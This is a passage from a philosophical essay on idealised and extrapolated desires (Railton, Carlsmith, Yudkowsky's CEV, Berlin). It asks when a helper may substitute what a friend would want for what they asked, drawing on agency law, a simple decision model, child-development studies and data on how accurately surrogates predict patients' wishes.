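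The campaigner may likewise want to do good, but learn that banning green shoes doesn't do any. Or they may have no false beliefs about shoes, and give up the campaign because they dislike how much bitterness they find behind it.

Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) describes eight cases that make people want to correct someone's values by idealising them. In one, Alfred walks his puppy Doggo in the park to make it happy, but aliens built Doggo and it feels nothing. Alfred is mistaken about what the walks achieve, and Carlsmith thinks this is the only one of the eight cases that is straightforwardly a factual mistake. Betty, whom he adapts from an example of Yudkowsky's, supports a cause because she wants to impress her friend, and would drop it if she realised this. Denny knows that the price of a grand piano would save several lives, but would give the money away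 only if he pictured those lives more vividly. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't.

To say what the better selves of these three would want, we have to undo the effects of a motive, add imagination, or let one desire override another. None of the three is mainly wrong about how to get what they want. Carlsmith sometimes wonders whether people find the general theory attractive because they confuse it with the familiar practice of correcting mistakes about how to get what one wants.

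The orange juice case also assumes that we can change a belief and hold the desires fixed. Ricky Loynd (2007), in a comment on Yudkowsky's proposal for AI, doubted that anyone can do this in general. He argued that most human goals contain further beliefs and expectations, and those contain others. If we keep stripping them away, we end up with biological drives that animals also have. When someone we love dies, we grieve for their memories, hopes and convictions, including the mistaken ones, rather than for their mix of drives, which an identical twin may share. Loynd concluded that unless Yudkowsky can say exactly which beliefs to replace, the extrapolation discards what we value in each other.

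This overstates the danger, because extrapolation replaces false beliefs with true ones and leaves the true ones in place. A friend who learns what is in the refrigerator keeps all their memories. But Loynd is right that examples with a clear line don't show that a line can always be drawn. Suppose the friend loves orange juice because they believe their mother squeezed it for them every morning, when in fact she poured it from a carton. After learning this, the friend might still love it or might never enjoy it again. Before they find out, it may be impossible to say whether the belief about the squeezing is a reason for the desire or part of what they desire.

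Someone replying to Loynd suggested that the creator of Time Cube, a website claiming that each day is really four simultaneous days, might not remain the same person if his beliefs were corrected. Another participant granted that some minds may be too tangled to extrapolate, but said that their own mind certainly contained values that did not depend on beliefs. That seems true of most people, who would still prefer comfort to pain however much their beliefs were corrected. It is less obvious that the values people argue about are also independent of beliefs.

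### Railton's argument from small steps

The best case for continuity is in a footnote to Railton's *Moral Realism*. He asks whether there is any definite answer to what A+, the fully informed version of a person, would want. We think there are fairly definite answers about how someone's desires would change if a limited set of their beliefs changed. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving for it. A large change of belief can be made up of limited ones, so the facts that support our judgements about each limited change might support an extrapolation "all the way to A+".

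The argument starts with a person's present beliefs and a list of the facts they lack. We add one fact, as in the lemonade case, and work out what the person would then want. We add another fact to the result, and continue until the list runs out. If every step has a definite answer and the order of the steps doesn't change the final result, then there is a definite thing the person would want if they knew everything.

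Railton calls the condition about order "a big 'if'". Even ten facts can come in 3,628,800 orders, and the argument works only if they all lead to the same desires.

Railton adds a second route that avoids the individual steps. People with very different desires tend to have very different beliefs, and their desires become more alike as their beliefs do. If the description of A+ settles everything A+ believes, which Railton calls "another big 'if'", it may also settle nearly everything A+ wants. With a general theory of how beliefs and desires vary together, we could work out those wants from facts about A, without referring to an imaginary person.

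The observation is reasonable, but it doesn't give Railton enough support, because desires also shape beliefs. A woman who has always wanted to be a barrister will know a lot of law by thirty, and her brother who wanted to farm will know about soil. Their beliefs differ because they wanted different things, and teaching each what the other knows might not make them want the same things.

Both routes concern whether an answer exists, but a helper also has to find it. Suppose a helper predicts the effect of each added fact correctly 99 times in 100, and one wrong prediction spoils the result. If errors are independent, the chance of getting through 100 steps without one is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. A helper can therefore be almost sure about the lemonade without being justified in confidence about the friend's opinions after a hundred lessons, even if Railton is right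 that the friend would have definite ones.

### Two arguments in two orders

A friend who hears first that the juice has run out and then that there is lemonade will want the same thing as a friend who hears about the lemonade first. The order of moral arguments can matter, though, because one argument may change how a person weighs the next.

Suppose Nora has some money to give away. She could help an old friend retrain for a new job or donate to a charity that protects strangers from malaria. She knows all the relevant facts, and she hears two arguments. The impartial argument is that a stranger's suffering is just as bad as a friend's, and that our loyalties are accidents of where we grew up, so we shouldn't treat them as a guide to what matters. The argument from loyalty is that caring about particular people is a large part of what makes life worth living, so when a neat principle implies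 that we should abandon a friend, we should distrust the principle.

Suppose Nora's trust in general principles and her trust in her feelings of loyalty both start at 0.5, and an argument persuades her only if her trust in what it relies on is at least 0.4. Accepting the impartial argument, which relies on principles, lowers her trust in her feelings of loyalty to 0.2. Accepting the argument from loyalty, which relies on those feelings, lowers her trust in principles to 0.2.

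If Nora hears the impartial argument first, she accepts it, is unmoved by the argument from loyalty, and gives the money to the charity. If she hears the argument from loyalty first, she accepts it, finds the impartial argument glib, and helps her friend. She hears the same arguments and knows the same facts either way, but her final desires differ. Hearing everything again would not remove the difference, because she would still have little trust in the kind of consideration she heard second.

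A defender of extrapolation who says that one of the two orders distorts Nora's judgement would have to say which. Yudkowsky relies here on the person's own standards for a valid argument, but the two arguments change those standards. Each later Nora would say that she had learned something and that the other had fallen for a bad argument.

Railton allows that A+ might find several sets of wants equally appealing, in which case several things could be equally good for A, and a person's good would be "just pluralistic". That would fit Nora's case if she found both gifts attractive and couldn't choose, but it fits less well here because each of the later Noras thinks her own choice is better. A defender can still say that the two gifts are incomparable. That answer is tolerable when only one sum of money is at stake, but more awkward if Nora wanted to know whether loyalty matters at all.

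The example shows only that order could matter, and how often it does is an empirical question. Carlsmith points out that ordinary lives depend heavily on order. In his illustration, you fall for Suzy, a trainee doctor who likes Stoic philosophy and cryptocurrency, and follow her to Delaware. Soon you are reading Seneca and spending your evenings with libertarians. A fully informed person would eventually meet everybody and read everything. The influence of early meetings might then fade, but we can't find out from people who have read only a few hundred books.

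### Whether one mind could judge every life

Even if order made no difference, the idea of a person who knows everything may not make sense. David Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Brandt's test of repeated and vivid exposure to the facts. Brandt imagines a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles, and advises him to ask whether he would prefer the new post after this exposure. Velleman objects that the same fact can be presented in different ways, all of them accurate, which may not have the same effect on what the professor wants. He could study average commuting times, or watch a film of the evening traffic. Requiring vividness doesn't settle how he should picture the traffic, because different films of it could be equally vivid.

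Denny's piano raises the same difficulty. He would give his money away if he vividly imagined the lives it would save, but he could also vividly imagine playing Schubert every evening for thirty years. Lemonade, too, can be described as a cold glass on a hot day or as several spoonfuls of sugar dissolved in water. The description hardly matters for a drink, because the friend already knows what lemonade is like, but it may largely determine a choice between careers or moral outlooks. Giving the person every accurate description doesn't fully solve the problem, since somebody still has to decide how long to dwell on each.

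Before defending informed desires against Enoch, Sobel argued that requiring *full* information is too demanding. Sobel (1994) calls the approach "unworkable" in the abstract of *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. The two positions are compatible, because it can make sense to improve someone's understanding of the options without supposing that one mind could understand them all perfectly.

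A person choosing between whole lives would need to know what each is like for the one who lives it. A contented villager may never have wondered about living anywhere else. An adviser who has also lived as an admiral and a concert pianist can't experience the village as she does, because part of her experience is that nothing else tempts her. We could have the adviser live each life in turn, forget it, and keep only a score. But a nine from the villager and a nine from the admiral may not mean the same thing. The adviser would then face much the same problem as anyone comparing the happiness of two people. *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) refers to Allan Gibbard's defence of the view that this problem arises within a single person's life as much as between people.

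Murphy reports that Sobel thought the limitations that full information removes help to shape our capacity to value things as we do. Murphy compares this to the complaint that Rawls's imaginary founders of a just society, who choose its principles without knowing who they are, are too detached from any particular life to choose anything. The objection doesn't apply to the orange juice case, because a friend who learns about the lemonade gains one fact and keeps all their ordinary limitations.

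Rosati also questions the idealised self's authority. According to a review by Kurt Norlin (1995), she starts from the requirement that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Many philosophers like informed-desire theories because they seem to meet this requirement. Loeb (1995) explains the attraction in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* by saying that it is hard to see why you should take an interest in your own good if it has nothing to do with your motives. But if learning everything would turn you into someone whose wishes you don't care about, a theory that relies on those wishes loses that advantage.

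In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Gerald Beaulieu describes one of Rosati's reasons for denying that these judgments have authority. Rosati objects that the theory identifies a person with their present motives and adds information, but people also have ideals about what kind of person to be, and these can conflict with their motives. A hot-tempered man who hopes to become gentle may not want advice from a better-informed version of himself who has the same temper. Beaulieu replies that the man's hope is itself one of his motives, so the better-informed version will share it.

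This answers the complaint that the theory ignores ideals, but it doesn't settle how much ideals should count. Carlsmith raises that question with the example of Harriet, who wants her colleague to suffer but also wants not to want this. Most people want the ideal Harriet to lose the cruel desire. Carlsmith asks why, if both are just desires, the desire about her other desire should take priority.

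Muehlhauser and Williamson (2012), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, offer a way round some of these objections. They point out that CEV is a proposal for finding out what people value, not an account of what value is, so it needn't appeal to one adviser who has seen everything. Borrowing an idea from Nick Bostrom, they suggest it could use something like a parliament in which different versions of a person bargain with one another. The villager and the admiral could then each know their own life properly, and no single adviser would have to hold both lives in mind.

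The suggestion helps with Sobel's problem, but it requires choosing seats and voting rules. It is more useful to someone deciding what to do than to the theory in the Arbital essay. A rough procedure for finding out what is right may still be the best one available. But if "right" *refers* to the output of extrapolating my mind, as Yudkowsky says there, then different voting rules would give the word different meanings, and the theory would have to specify which rule is the real one.

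### A music festival and a possible circle

Xuanpu Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that Railton's account fails when it reaches things that are good for their own sake. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because they lead to health. David, by contrast, is miserable in a foreign city and wants to turn on the radio, which is broadcasting dull news. There is a music festival near his flat that he doesn't know about, and listening to music is good for him in itself. The ideal David would presumably want him to go. Zhuang asks how we could know this, and finds fault with each possible answer:

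- Perhaps only the ideal David knows. Then we must already know that music is good for David before we can say what his ideal self would want, and the account is circular.
- Perhaps we know because David is already a music fan. Then his good depends on his present state of mind, and the account isn't realist in the way Railton wants. It also leaves out people who have never heard music but would love it.
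- Perhaps we know because David would become a fan if he were fully informed. But if music does nothing for him now, this gives the actual David no reason to go.

The charge of circularity seems to confuse how we find out what is good for David with what makes it good for him. Railton can say that facts about David's ears, brain and history explain why his ideal self would want him to go, whether or not we can discover those facts. The account would be circular if the ideal David decided what to want by asking what is good for David. Carlsmith describes how this happens if "good" means "what I would judge good with full information". A fully informed person who asks whether pleasure is good is then only asking whether they judge it good, and to answer that they have to ask the same question again. Carlsmith notes that a theory can avoid this by relying on an attitude such as desire, which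 a person can have without first judging what is valuable.

The complaint about present states also fails against Railton. He requires that a person's good be independent of what anyone *thinks* it is, and he includes the person's tastes, and their ability to acquire new ones, among the facts that determine it. The case in which David would have to change before he enjoyed the festival is a more serious problem, because it raises Rosati's worry about authority again. Railton has part of an answer, since the ideal David is choosing for the actual one and would hardly send him to an evening he would hate. But if David would come to love music only after a year of lessons, Railton has to say that this future enjoyment already counts for him, and Zhuang denies that it does. Zhuang concludes only that the analysis in its current version does not link the facts to reasons.

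### Choosing how to extrapolate

Carlsmith thinks the deepest difficulty is specifying the right way to idealise a person. He imagines an agent with "maximise paperclips" written in a slot in its program. We could make the agent far better informed and then check that the contents of the slot hadn't changed. Humans have no such slot. On idealising theories, a person's values are whatever the idealising process produces, so we can't tell a good process from a bad one by checking whether it has preserved those values.

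Carlsmith imagines galaxy Joe, a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants a world of tiny mirrored machines that compute something he can't explain to an ordinary human, though he says it is a little like happiness and probably not conscious. Carlsmith can create either that world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. But he can't tell from this whether the process would teach him something or turn him into an alien.

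The same problem arises in a smaller case. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors, but regularly turns its readers into egoists. You are an altruist, and you learn that it would convert you too. Reading it might enlighten you or brainwash you, and you can't tell which from the fact that you would afterwards call it an education. One possible test is whether the same method could persuade you of anything at all, as a hypnotic pattern might. But the novel may work only because of its particular content. We also acquire many values we are happy with, such as love of a home town, through a process that would just as easily have attached us to a different town.

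We could choose the idealisation process based on the person's actual attitudes, but people are internally conflicted about how to make up their minds, and they can be wrong about it. We could instead use the attitudes they would have after idealisation, but we need a process before we can know what those are. Carlsmith compares this to choosing the best voting procedure by voting on it with the best procedure. It also isn't enough that the person would approve of the process after going through it, because competent brainwashing would pass that test.

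Carlsmith takes two replies seriously. One is that almost every reasonable process may lead to similar values in the long run. The other is that, if they don't, we might put up with some vagueness, as we do about who counts as bald. Few of anyone's plausible ideal selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so a person who did so would be making a mistake, even if those selves disagreed about much else. A reader of Carlsmith's essay added that we could move by "baby steps", with the self at each step approving the next, and leave later decisions about how to idealise to a slightly wiser self. Carlsmith thought this version was reasonable to rely on. The same reader warned that even the early steps involve value judgements, because they can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

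Carlsmith concludes that ideal selves are best treated as advisers. You may be foolish to ignore them, but at some points you have to choose what to become, because there is nothing yet to discover. The baby steps are Railton's small changes used as a policy for deciding. They let someone act sensibly without assuming, as the theory of "right" must, that every path ends in the same place.

### Distance, spread and muddle

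Yudkowsky anticipated part of this in 2004 by proposing three measures of how far an extrapolation can be trusted. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant.

*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. A person's actual decision is at distance zero. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would need a long education and a lot of argument before the result seemed obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible, which is different from finding it outrageous.

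The lemonade is a very short distance from the request for juice, since one sentence explains it. If the friend would come to prefer bitter green tea after drinking it for a year, that preference is at a medium distance. Moral questions cover the whole range too. A donor who learns that a charity's director has stolen the money will agree at once to give elsewhere. The man who wants revenge on the Capulets would give it up only after a long talk, so that change is probably at a medium distance. Yudkowsky also puts Fred's abandoning his plan to kill Steve at a medium distance. Galaxy Joe's mirrors are at a long distance.

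Distance combines how hard a conclusion is to explain with how weak the support for it is, and one can be high when the other is low. The guess that a friend you met yesterday would love ginger beer is easy to explain but rests on flimsy evidence. A long proof may be very hard to explain even though each step is secure.

*Spread* is how unpredictable the outcome is. Yudkowsky's example is a person who has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Another is a friend who picks lemonade on some days and ginger beer on others, for no reason anyone can find. Nora's answer to a moral question also has spread. If she is equally likely to hear either argument first, she ends up impartial in half her possible futures and loyal in the other half.

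Spread includes outcomes that depend on real chance, on unknown facts and on calculations nobody can complete. A helper who doesn't know a friend's settled taste will therefore report the same spread as one whose friend has no settled taste, even though asking the friend would help only in the first case. Further extrapolation can reduce or increase spread. Someone torn between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person. But if they haven't decided what kind of person to be, that uncertainty may affect thousands of later choices.

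*Muddle* is self-contradiction. If you would not want a banana once you had one, but would complain indignantly if you didn't get one, your volition about bananas is muddled. So is that of a friend who sends back the lemonade because it isn't juice, but would have sulked if you had brought nothing. A moral example is someone who would never forgive you for telling them about a partner's affair, and would never forgive you for hiding it either. More information may not remove such a muddle, though reflection sometimes will. Carlsmith's Giovanni thinks it wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, acceptable to buy the suit instead of saving a distant child, and can see no moral difference between the two. These views conflict, but he knows he would give up the belief that there is no difference if he had to drop one.

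These measures partly answer the objections. Spread lets Yudkowsky accept that order can matter and record the disagreement between the two Noras without declaring either of them correct. It also covers cases where different versions of a person would rank two lives differently. Muddle covers a person's inner conflicts. Distance responds to Rosati by giving less weight to an idealised self the harder it is for the actual person to recognise. Yonatan Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reaches a related result from within Railton's theory. He argues that your informed self can't reasonably want you to want something unless you could rationally come to want it, and so can recommend only what it could reliably explain to you. Lonnie-Plus meets this condition because he could tell Lonnie about dehydration, but Galaxy Joe admits that he can't explain the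 mirrors, so he doesn't meet it.

The measures are much less help with Velleman's problem and with Carlsmith's choice of process, because we can calculate spread only after deciding how to extrapolate. Yudkowsky recognizes that calling a process extrapolation doesn't make it one, since someone could replace Fred with a potted plant, read messages in its waving leaves, and call that extrapolating his volition. Fred would object to the plant, but the egoist novel is harder to rule out, because successful brainwashing could score as well as a good education on these measures. The novel reliably converts its readers, so there is little spread. They are untroubled afterwards, so there is no muddle, and they find its message obvious in retrospect, which is how Yudkowsky describes a medium distance.

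The measures also fit poorly in the theory of what "right" means. That theory identifies rightness with a single fixed result for each person at each moment, and a wide spread suggests that there may be no such result. The measures work better as guides to action, which is how Yudkowsky uses them. He wants distance and spread to weaken a positive instruction much faster than a warning. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. He thinks this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have.

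The difference makes sense when waiting does little harm and the loss would be permanent. It makes less sense when doing nothing is harmful, as it would be for a traveller as dehydrated as Lonnie. Waiting to pour a drink usually does little harm. Suspecting that your friend would regret the lemonade if they knew more is a reason to wait, even if you can't say why they would regret it. But you have hardly any reason to pour birch sap just because you suspect they would love it for reasons neither of you could follow today.

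## Whether to bring the lemonade or ask first

A helper who has worked out exactly what the friend would want still has to decide whether to act on it or go back and ask. The best argument for asking is that a person has to give consent, and correctly predicting that she would give it doesn't mean she has. If you borrow a neighbour's ladder while she is out, you have taken it without her consent, even if you were sure she would say yes and she later tells you she would have.

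A friend who asks for orange juice has only given you permission to go to the kitchen, open the refrigerator and bring back juice. If the refrigerator is theirs and the lemonade is for a children's party tomorrow, their request doesn't allow you to open the lemonade. Arbital refers at one point to "your refrigerator", which would make the lemonade yours to give away. Even then, the friend gets to decide what they drink, and they chose juice.

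Keeping to the request also makes you easier to deal with. Someone who knows that you will either bring what they asked for or come back and tell them you couldn't can plan accordingly. If you substitute something else whenever you feel confident they would want it, they can't just ask for "some juice, please" and have to list the things they don't want as well.

But people who ask favours usually expect the helper to use some judgement. If a friend had to answer questions about details as minor as which glass to use, they would soon start fetching their own drinks.

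### How agency law reads an instruction

People often act for others in business, so lawyers have had to work out how much judgement an instruction allows. In law, the person who acts is the agent and the person they act for is the principal. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an American Law Institute summary of the American rules, an agent has authority to do what the principal has designated or implied, along with anything "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Open Casebook's *Agency*, part of an online law textbook, reproduces this test.

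The agent's reading of the instruction must be reasonable when the agent decides how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means by the words, that meaning counts. Otherwise, the agent must read them as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context and the agent's duty to the principal. The agent's idea of the principal's objectives must also fit what the principal has communicated and what a reasonable person would infer from the circumstances of the arrangement.

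The textbook illustrates this with someone hired to drive a package across the country. The driver may buy petrol at the principal's expense, because the package won't arrive without it, but may not buy a games console. In another example, an administrative assistant buys the boss a five-dollar coffee because of a magazine article and has the seller bill the boss. Open Casebook says this is probably unauthorised, because the assistant relied on the article and not on anything the boss had communicated.

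The same legal test gives sensible results for favours between friends. If the friend has just mowed the lawn and plainly wants a cold drink, lemonade serves an objective they have conveyed. If you know that this friend says "orange juice" to mean anything cold and sweet, that meaning counts. The birch sap is more like the coffee. You may be certain that the friend would love it, but not because of anything they have told you they want. The test therefore allows a helper to act on the intended request and its evident purpose, but not on everything the friend would want if informed.

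Because the test looks at what was reasonable at the time, a helper may have authority to bring lemonade even if the thirsty friend turns out to hate it, and may lack authority to get the coffee even if the boss enjoys it. The principal can also narrow the helper's authority. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a photographer lets her business manager endorse and deposit cheques, and the manager understands from what the photographer has said that she may do nothing more. A magazine then sends a cheque with a notice on the back that anyone who endorses it gives up all claims against the magazine. Under the Restatement's test, the manager presumably has no authority to give up those claims, even if she is sure that the photographer wouldn't mind. The friend who asks for "orange juice or nothing" has set a similar limit.

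### Berlin and the "real" self

Agency law relies on what a person has communicated. Political thinkers have sometimes gone much further and claimed to know what a person wills even when that person doesn't know it. *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1958) describes how that claim can become an excuse for tyranny.

Isaiah Berlin distinguished negative liberty, the area within which other people leave someone alone, from positive liberty, being one's own master. The wish to be one's own master is harmless in itself, but people who talk about self-mastery tend to divide a person into a self that should rule and a self that needs ruling. They identify the ruling self with reason, or with whatever would satisfy the person in the long run, and call it the "real" one. Some go on to identify it with a church or a state, which can then force people to obey and tell them they are free.

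Berlin accepted that coercing people is sometimes justifiable for the sake of a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. Someone who justifies coercion this way claims at most that the people concerned would not resist if they were rational and understood their interests as the coercer does. Berlin objected to the further claim that they are already aiming at the goal, whatever they say. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what a person would choose if he were something he is not with what he actually seeks and chooses. If the two were the same, nobody could complain of being coerced for their own good, because they would have willed it all along.

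Berlin's test allows a helper to say "my friend would want lemonade if they knew about the refrigerator", but not "lemonade is what my friend really chose". Yudkowsky remarks that we simply say "Fred wants box B", which leaves out the "if" that Berlin wanted to keep. This shorthand is harmless when the helper is handing over a box. It becomes more dangerous the less the imagined Fred resembles the real one, and it is most dangerous when the real Fred is objecting.

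Bringing lemonade is not coercion in Berlin's sense, which requires other people to interfere deliberately with what someone could otherwise do. The friend can still leave the glass on the table and go out for juice. Pouring the last of the juice down the sink so that the friend has to drink water would count, and hiding it might too. Pouring it away would also be *paternalism*, overriding someone's choice for their own good. Berlin thought even that could be justified, so long as nobody disguised it. In a 1962 television interview, transcribed on the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty* page, he said that people need other goods besides freedom and sometimes have to be given them whether they want them or not, but that "curtailing freedom isn't the same as freedom". A helper who swaps the juice for water and says "I thought it would be better for you" is at least not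 disguising the paternalism.

### The point where the friend would readily agree

Yudkowsky sees a similar danger and proposes that, in everyday life, a helpful human should not extrapolate a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, which is a short distance in his terms. He argues that people are too unreliable at extrapolating, and that evolution has left them too fond of interfering in other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision stands. Yudkowsky would not believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred protested. He notes that society makes exceptions, such as for parents and children, and calls them dangerous.

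The rule clearly allows bringing lemonade to a thirsty friend, but not bringing water for the sake of their health if they have already heard about the sugar. But the helper has to predict whether the friend would readily agree, and may get this wrong. Even a friend who readily agrees that lemonade was a good idea may still say that the helper should have asked first.

Both of Yudkowsky's reasons concern human failings. They would not apply to a helper who predicted perfectly and had no urge to meddle, whereas the argument about the ladder would. His rule therefore protects the friend less than a right to decide would, although the two rarely differ in practice, because people predict imperfectly and like to meddle.

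He then describes a case that seems to go against the rule, in which you give Fred a genie that tries to explain why his wish is dangerous, but grants it anyway once Fred indignantly orders it to stop talking back and obey. Yudkowsky doesn't think this gift would help Fred. He says he doesn't see much of a moral distinction between "murder by genie bottle and murder by bullet", and concludes that humans and genies need different precautions.

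Fred refuses to listen to the genie's argument, which is different from hearing it and disagreeing, so the genie may not satisfy the rule just by offering the argument and then giving way. The rule also forbids helpers to impose their own idea of what Fred wants, but it doesn't oblige them to carry out whatever he orders. If a friend demands the poisoned juice from Yudkowsky's other example and won't let you explain, you can leave the bottle where it is without forcing anything else on them. The genie case casts doubt on the helpfulness of whoever gave Fred the genie, much as we would blame someone who gave a drunk friend the car keys after a short warning.

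The case is harder if Fred has listened, understood the danger and still wants his wish, which will hurt only him. "That settles it" suggests we should respect his decision, but the comparison with murder suggests nobody should grant the wish, and Yudkowsky does not say which consideration is stronger. Someone who helps Fred by hand can at least refuse to take part without stopping him from trying.

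### When asking is worth the trouble

If lemonade is within what the friend has left open, the helper can weigh the convenience of just bringing it against the risk of being wrong. Let

- *p* be the chance that the friend wants the lemonade,
- *v* be its value to them if they do,
- *c* be the harm if they don't, such as a wasted glass and some irritation,
- *a* be the cost of asking, to both of you.

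Suppose that asking settles the matter, so that the friend gets lemonade if they want it and otherwise gets nothing, which counts as zero. Then

bringing it unasked is worth pv − (1 − p)c,

asking first is worth pv − a.

The value of a wanted lemonade, pv, appears in both lines, because a friend who wants it gets it either way. Subtracting one line from the other leaves a simple condition: bringing it unasked is better only when

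a > (1 − p)c.

The right-hand side is the expected harm of a wrong guess. Take p = 0.69, the chance of thirst worked out earlier from the request alone, and assume for now that every thirsty friend would like lemonade. Let v = 8 and a = 1.

| | c = 2 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm of a wrong guess | 0.62 | 1.24 |
| Value of bringing it unasked | 4.90 | 4.28 |
| Value of asking first | 4.52 | 4.52 |

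The helper should bring the lemonade if c, the harm of an unwanted glass, is 2, and ask first if c is 4. Bringing it and asking are equally good when c is about 3.2. If only nine in ten thirsty friends would like lemonade, p, the probability that the friend wants it, falls to about 0.62, but the advice for both values of c stays the same. If there is a mixing bowl on the counter and p is 0.20, the expected harm of bringing the lemonade is 1.6 even when c is 2, so the helper should ask.

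Since v drops out of the comparison, a helper can't justify skipping the question by how much the friend would enjoy the drink. But v does affect whether the lemonade is worth the bother at all. If v were only 1, asking would be worth 0.69 − 1, which is less than zero, so the helper would do better to just report that there is no juice.

Asking does not always settle the matter. Many people say "lemonade's fine" to avoid giving trouble. Suppose that a quarter of the friends who don't want lemonade would accept it politely. Asking then prevents only three quarters of the harm, and the condition becomes

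a > 0.75(1 − p)c.

With c = 4, the right-hand side is 0.93, so bringing the drink is slightly better after all. A helper who knows the friend is polite would do better to ask an open question, such as "There's no juice. What would you like?"

In the examination variant nobody can ask, so *a* is effectively infinite and the condition always holds. The helper then has to choose between bringing lemonade and leaving nothing, and lemonade is better when pv exceeds (1 − p)c, which is true in both columns of the table. A friend can also answer in advance. Many online grocers let customers say, before anyone packs the order, whether they will accept substitutes. That one answer replaces many guesses, and it means the customer has actually agreed.

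A possible allergy changes the calculation because a rare outcome can be very bad. Suppose the friend has a one in a thousand chance of being allergic to something in the lemonade, and that bringing it would leave an allergic friend 500 units worse off than asking would. That adds 0.5 to the expected harm, raising the total in the c = 2 column from 0.62 to 1.12. This is more than the burden of asking, so the helper should now ask, even though the friend's tastes haven't changed and the lemonade is still very likely welcome. Unlike a stranger, a helper who has shared meals with the friend for years can treat the chance of an unknown allergy as close to zero.

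So far the sum includes drinks, trouble and illness, but not the friend's right to decide. As p approaches 1, the expected harm of a wrong guess approaches zero, and the slightest inconvenience becomes reason enough not to ask. That is tolerable for lemonade. But if you open a friend's post while they are at work, find a job offer, and are 99 per cent sure they will take it, you still shouldn't accept on their behalf to avoid a phone call, even if they could easily withdraw later.

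One fix is to add a term *d* for the harm of deciding in the friend's place, which applies even when the guess is right. The condition becomes a > (1 − p)c + d. In the first column of the table, asking is better if d is above 0.38. For a drink, d may be close to zero, and some friends would find the question more annoying than the substitution. It is large for a job offer.

This repair treats the right to decide as one more consideration that enough convenience could outweigh. Many people see it instead as a limit on which choices a helper may weigh this way at all. On that view, you first settle whether your friend has left the choice to you, roughly as agency law does, and weigh the considerations only if they have. This seems closer to how people treat one another's letters and bodies, and it explains the ladder case better, since the neighbour loses nothing she would mind losing. For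 a cold drink between friends, the two approaches nearly always lead to the same decision.

### Dried-up markers and chocolate

People start overriding requests very young. *When Kids Know Better* (Martin and Olson, 2013) reports three studies of what three-year-olds do when an adult asks for an object that won't serve her purpose. According to Nicholson, in *Three-Year-Olds Know Better*, 58 children looked at pairs of working and useless objects, such as a real phone and a toy one, or a good marker and a dried-up one. The experimenter then said she was going to pour water, write a note, put the note on a wall or make a phone call. When she asked for the useless object, the children handed her the working one more than two thirds of the time, Yale Daily News reported.

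In the second study, the experimenter wanted objects to throw in the bin, and the children gave her what she asked for whether it worked or not. This suggests that they didn't simply prefer things that work. In the third study, according to BPS Research Digest (2013), the children usually refused to hand over a faulty object for its ordinary use, but happily gave it up when the experimenter had an unconventional use that it suited. Some children also warned her when she was about to use the wrong object.

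These results show that small children give more weight to a goal than to the words of a request, but they don't show much about the lemonade case, because the experiment removed most of what makes that case difficult. The experimenter said what she was trying to do, the children had already examined the objects, and the working marker did everything she could have wanted from the dried-up one. Martin and Olson call this helping "paternalistic", but the experimenter was mistaken only about how to reach her goal, and she would presumably have welcomed the correction.

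A later experiment comes closer to the allergy case. In *What You Want Versus What's Good for You*, Martin, Lin and Olson (2016) tested 100 five-year-olds with a recipient who asked for chocolate. If chocolate would make the recipient sick, the children gave fruit snacks instead, but they did not override the request when the alternative was carrots. According to the abstract, five-year-olds consider what the recipient wants, what will happen if they get it, and what other help is available.

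That policy is sensible in a kitchen. If lemonade would make the friend ill, a helper looks for something else the friend would enjoy and doesn't use the allergy as a chance to improve their diet. But the children may have held back the carrots without considering the recipient's rights, because a five-year-old may not think of carrots as a present.

### How well relatives predict patients' wishes

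People in hospitals have to make this kind of guess when a patient can't be asked and a mistake could do great harm. When an adult patient loses the capacity to decide, doctors in many countries ask a surrogate, often a relative, for a *substituted judgment*, which is meant to be the decision the patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a counterfactual question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that the surrogate ought to choose the same. Even if the surrogate answers the question correctly, the moral claim still needs defending. Similarly, the helper in the kitchen could be right that the friend would want lemonade and might still need to ask the friend first.

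Relatives are not very good at predicting what a patient would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 studies of 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said what they would want in 151 hypothetical medical situations, and the surrogates tried to predict their answers. Over 19,526 paired responses, the surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question.

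The 68 per cent figure happens to be almost exactly the value of p in the lemonade calculation. A helper with that much confidence should bring the drink if an unwanted glass would do little harm, and ask if it would do more. A surrogate deciding about resuscitation acts on a weak guess because they can't ask the patient, as in the examination case, not because the guess is good enough.

Surrogates whom the patients had chosen themselves predicted no better than others, and having talked about treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy either. The second finding weighs against the idea that close friends can skip the question because they have discussed such things. A conversation about what matters in life, or about soft drinks, may not cover the decision that comes up. Choosing a surrogate can still be worthwhile, because a patient who names her sister gives her the authority to decide,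 which a stranger who predicts better would lack. Shalowitz and colleagues recommend studying whether surrogates bring patients and families benefits that don't depend on accuracy.

### Predictions by machine

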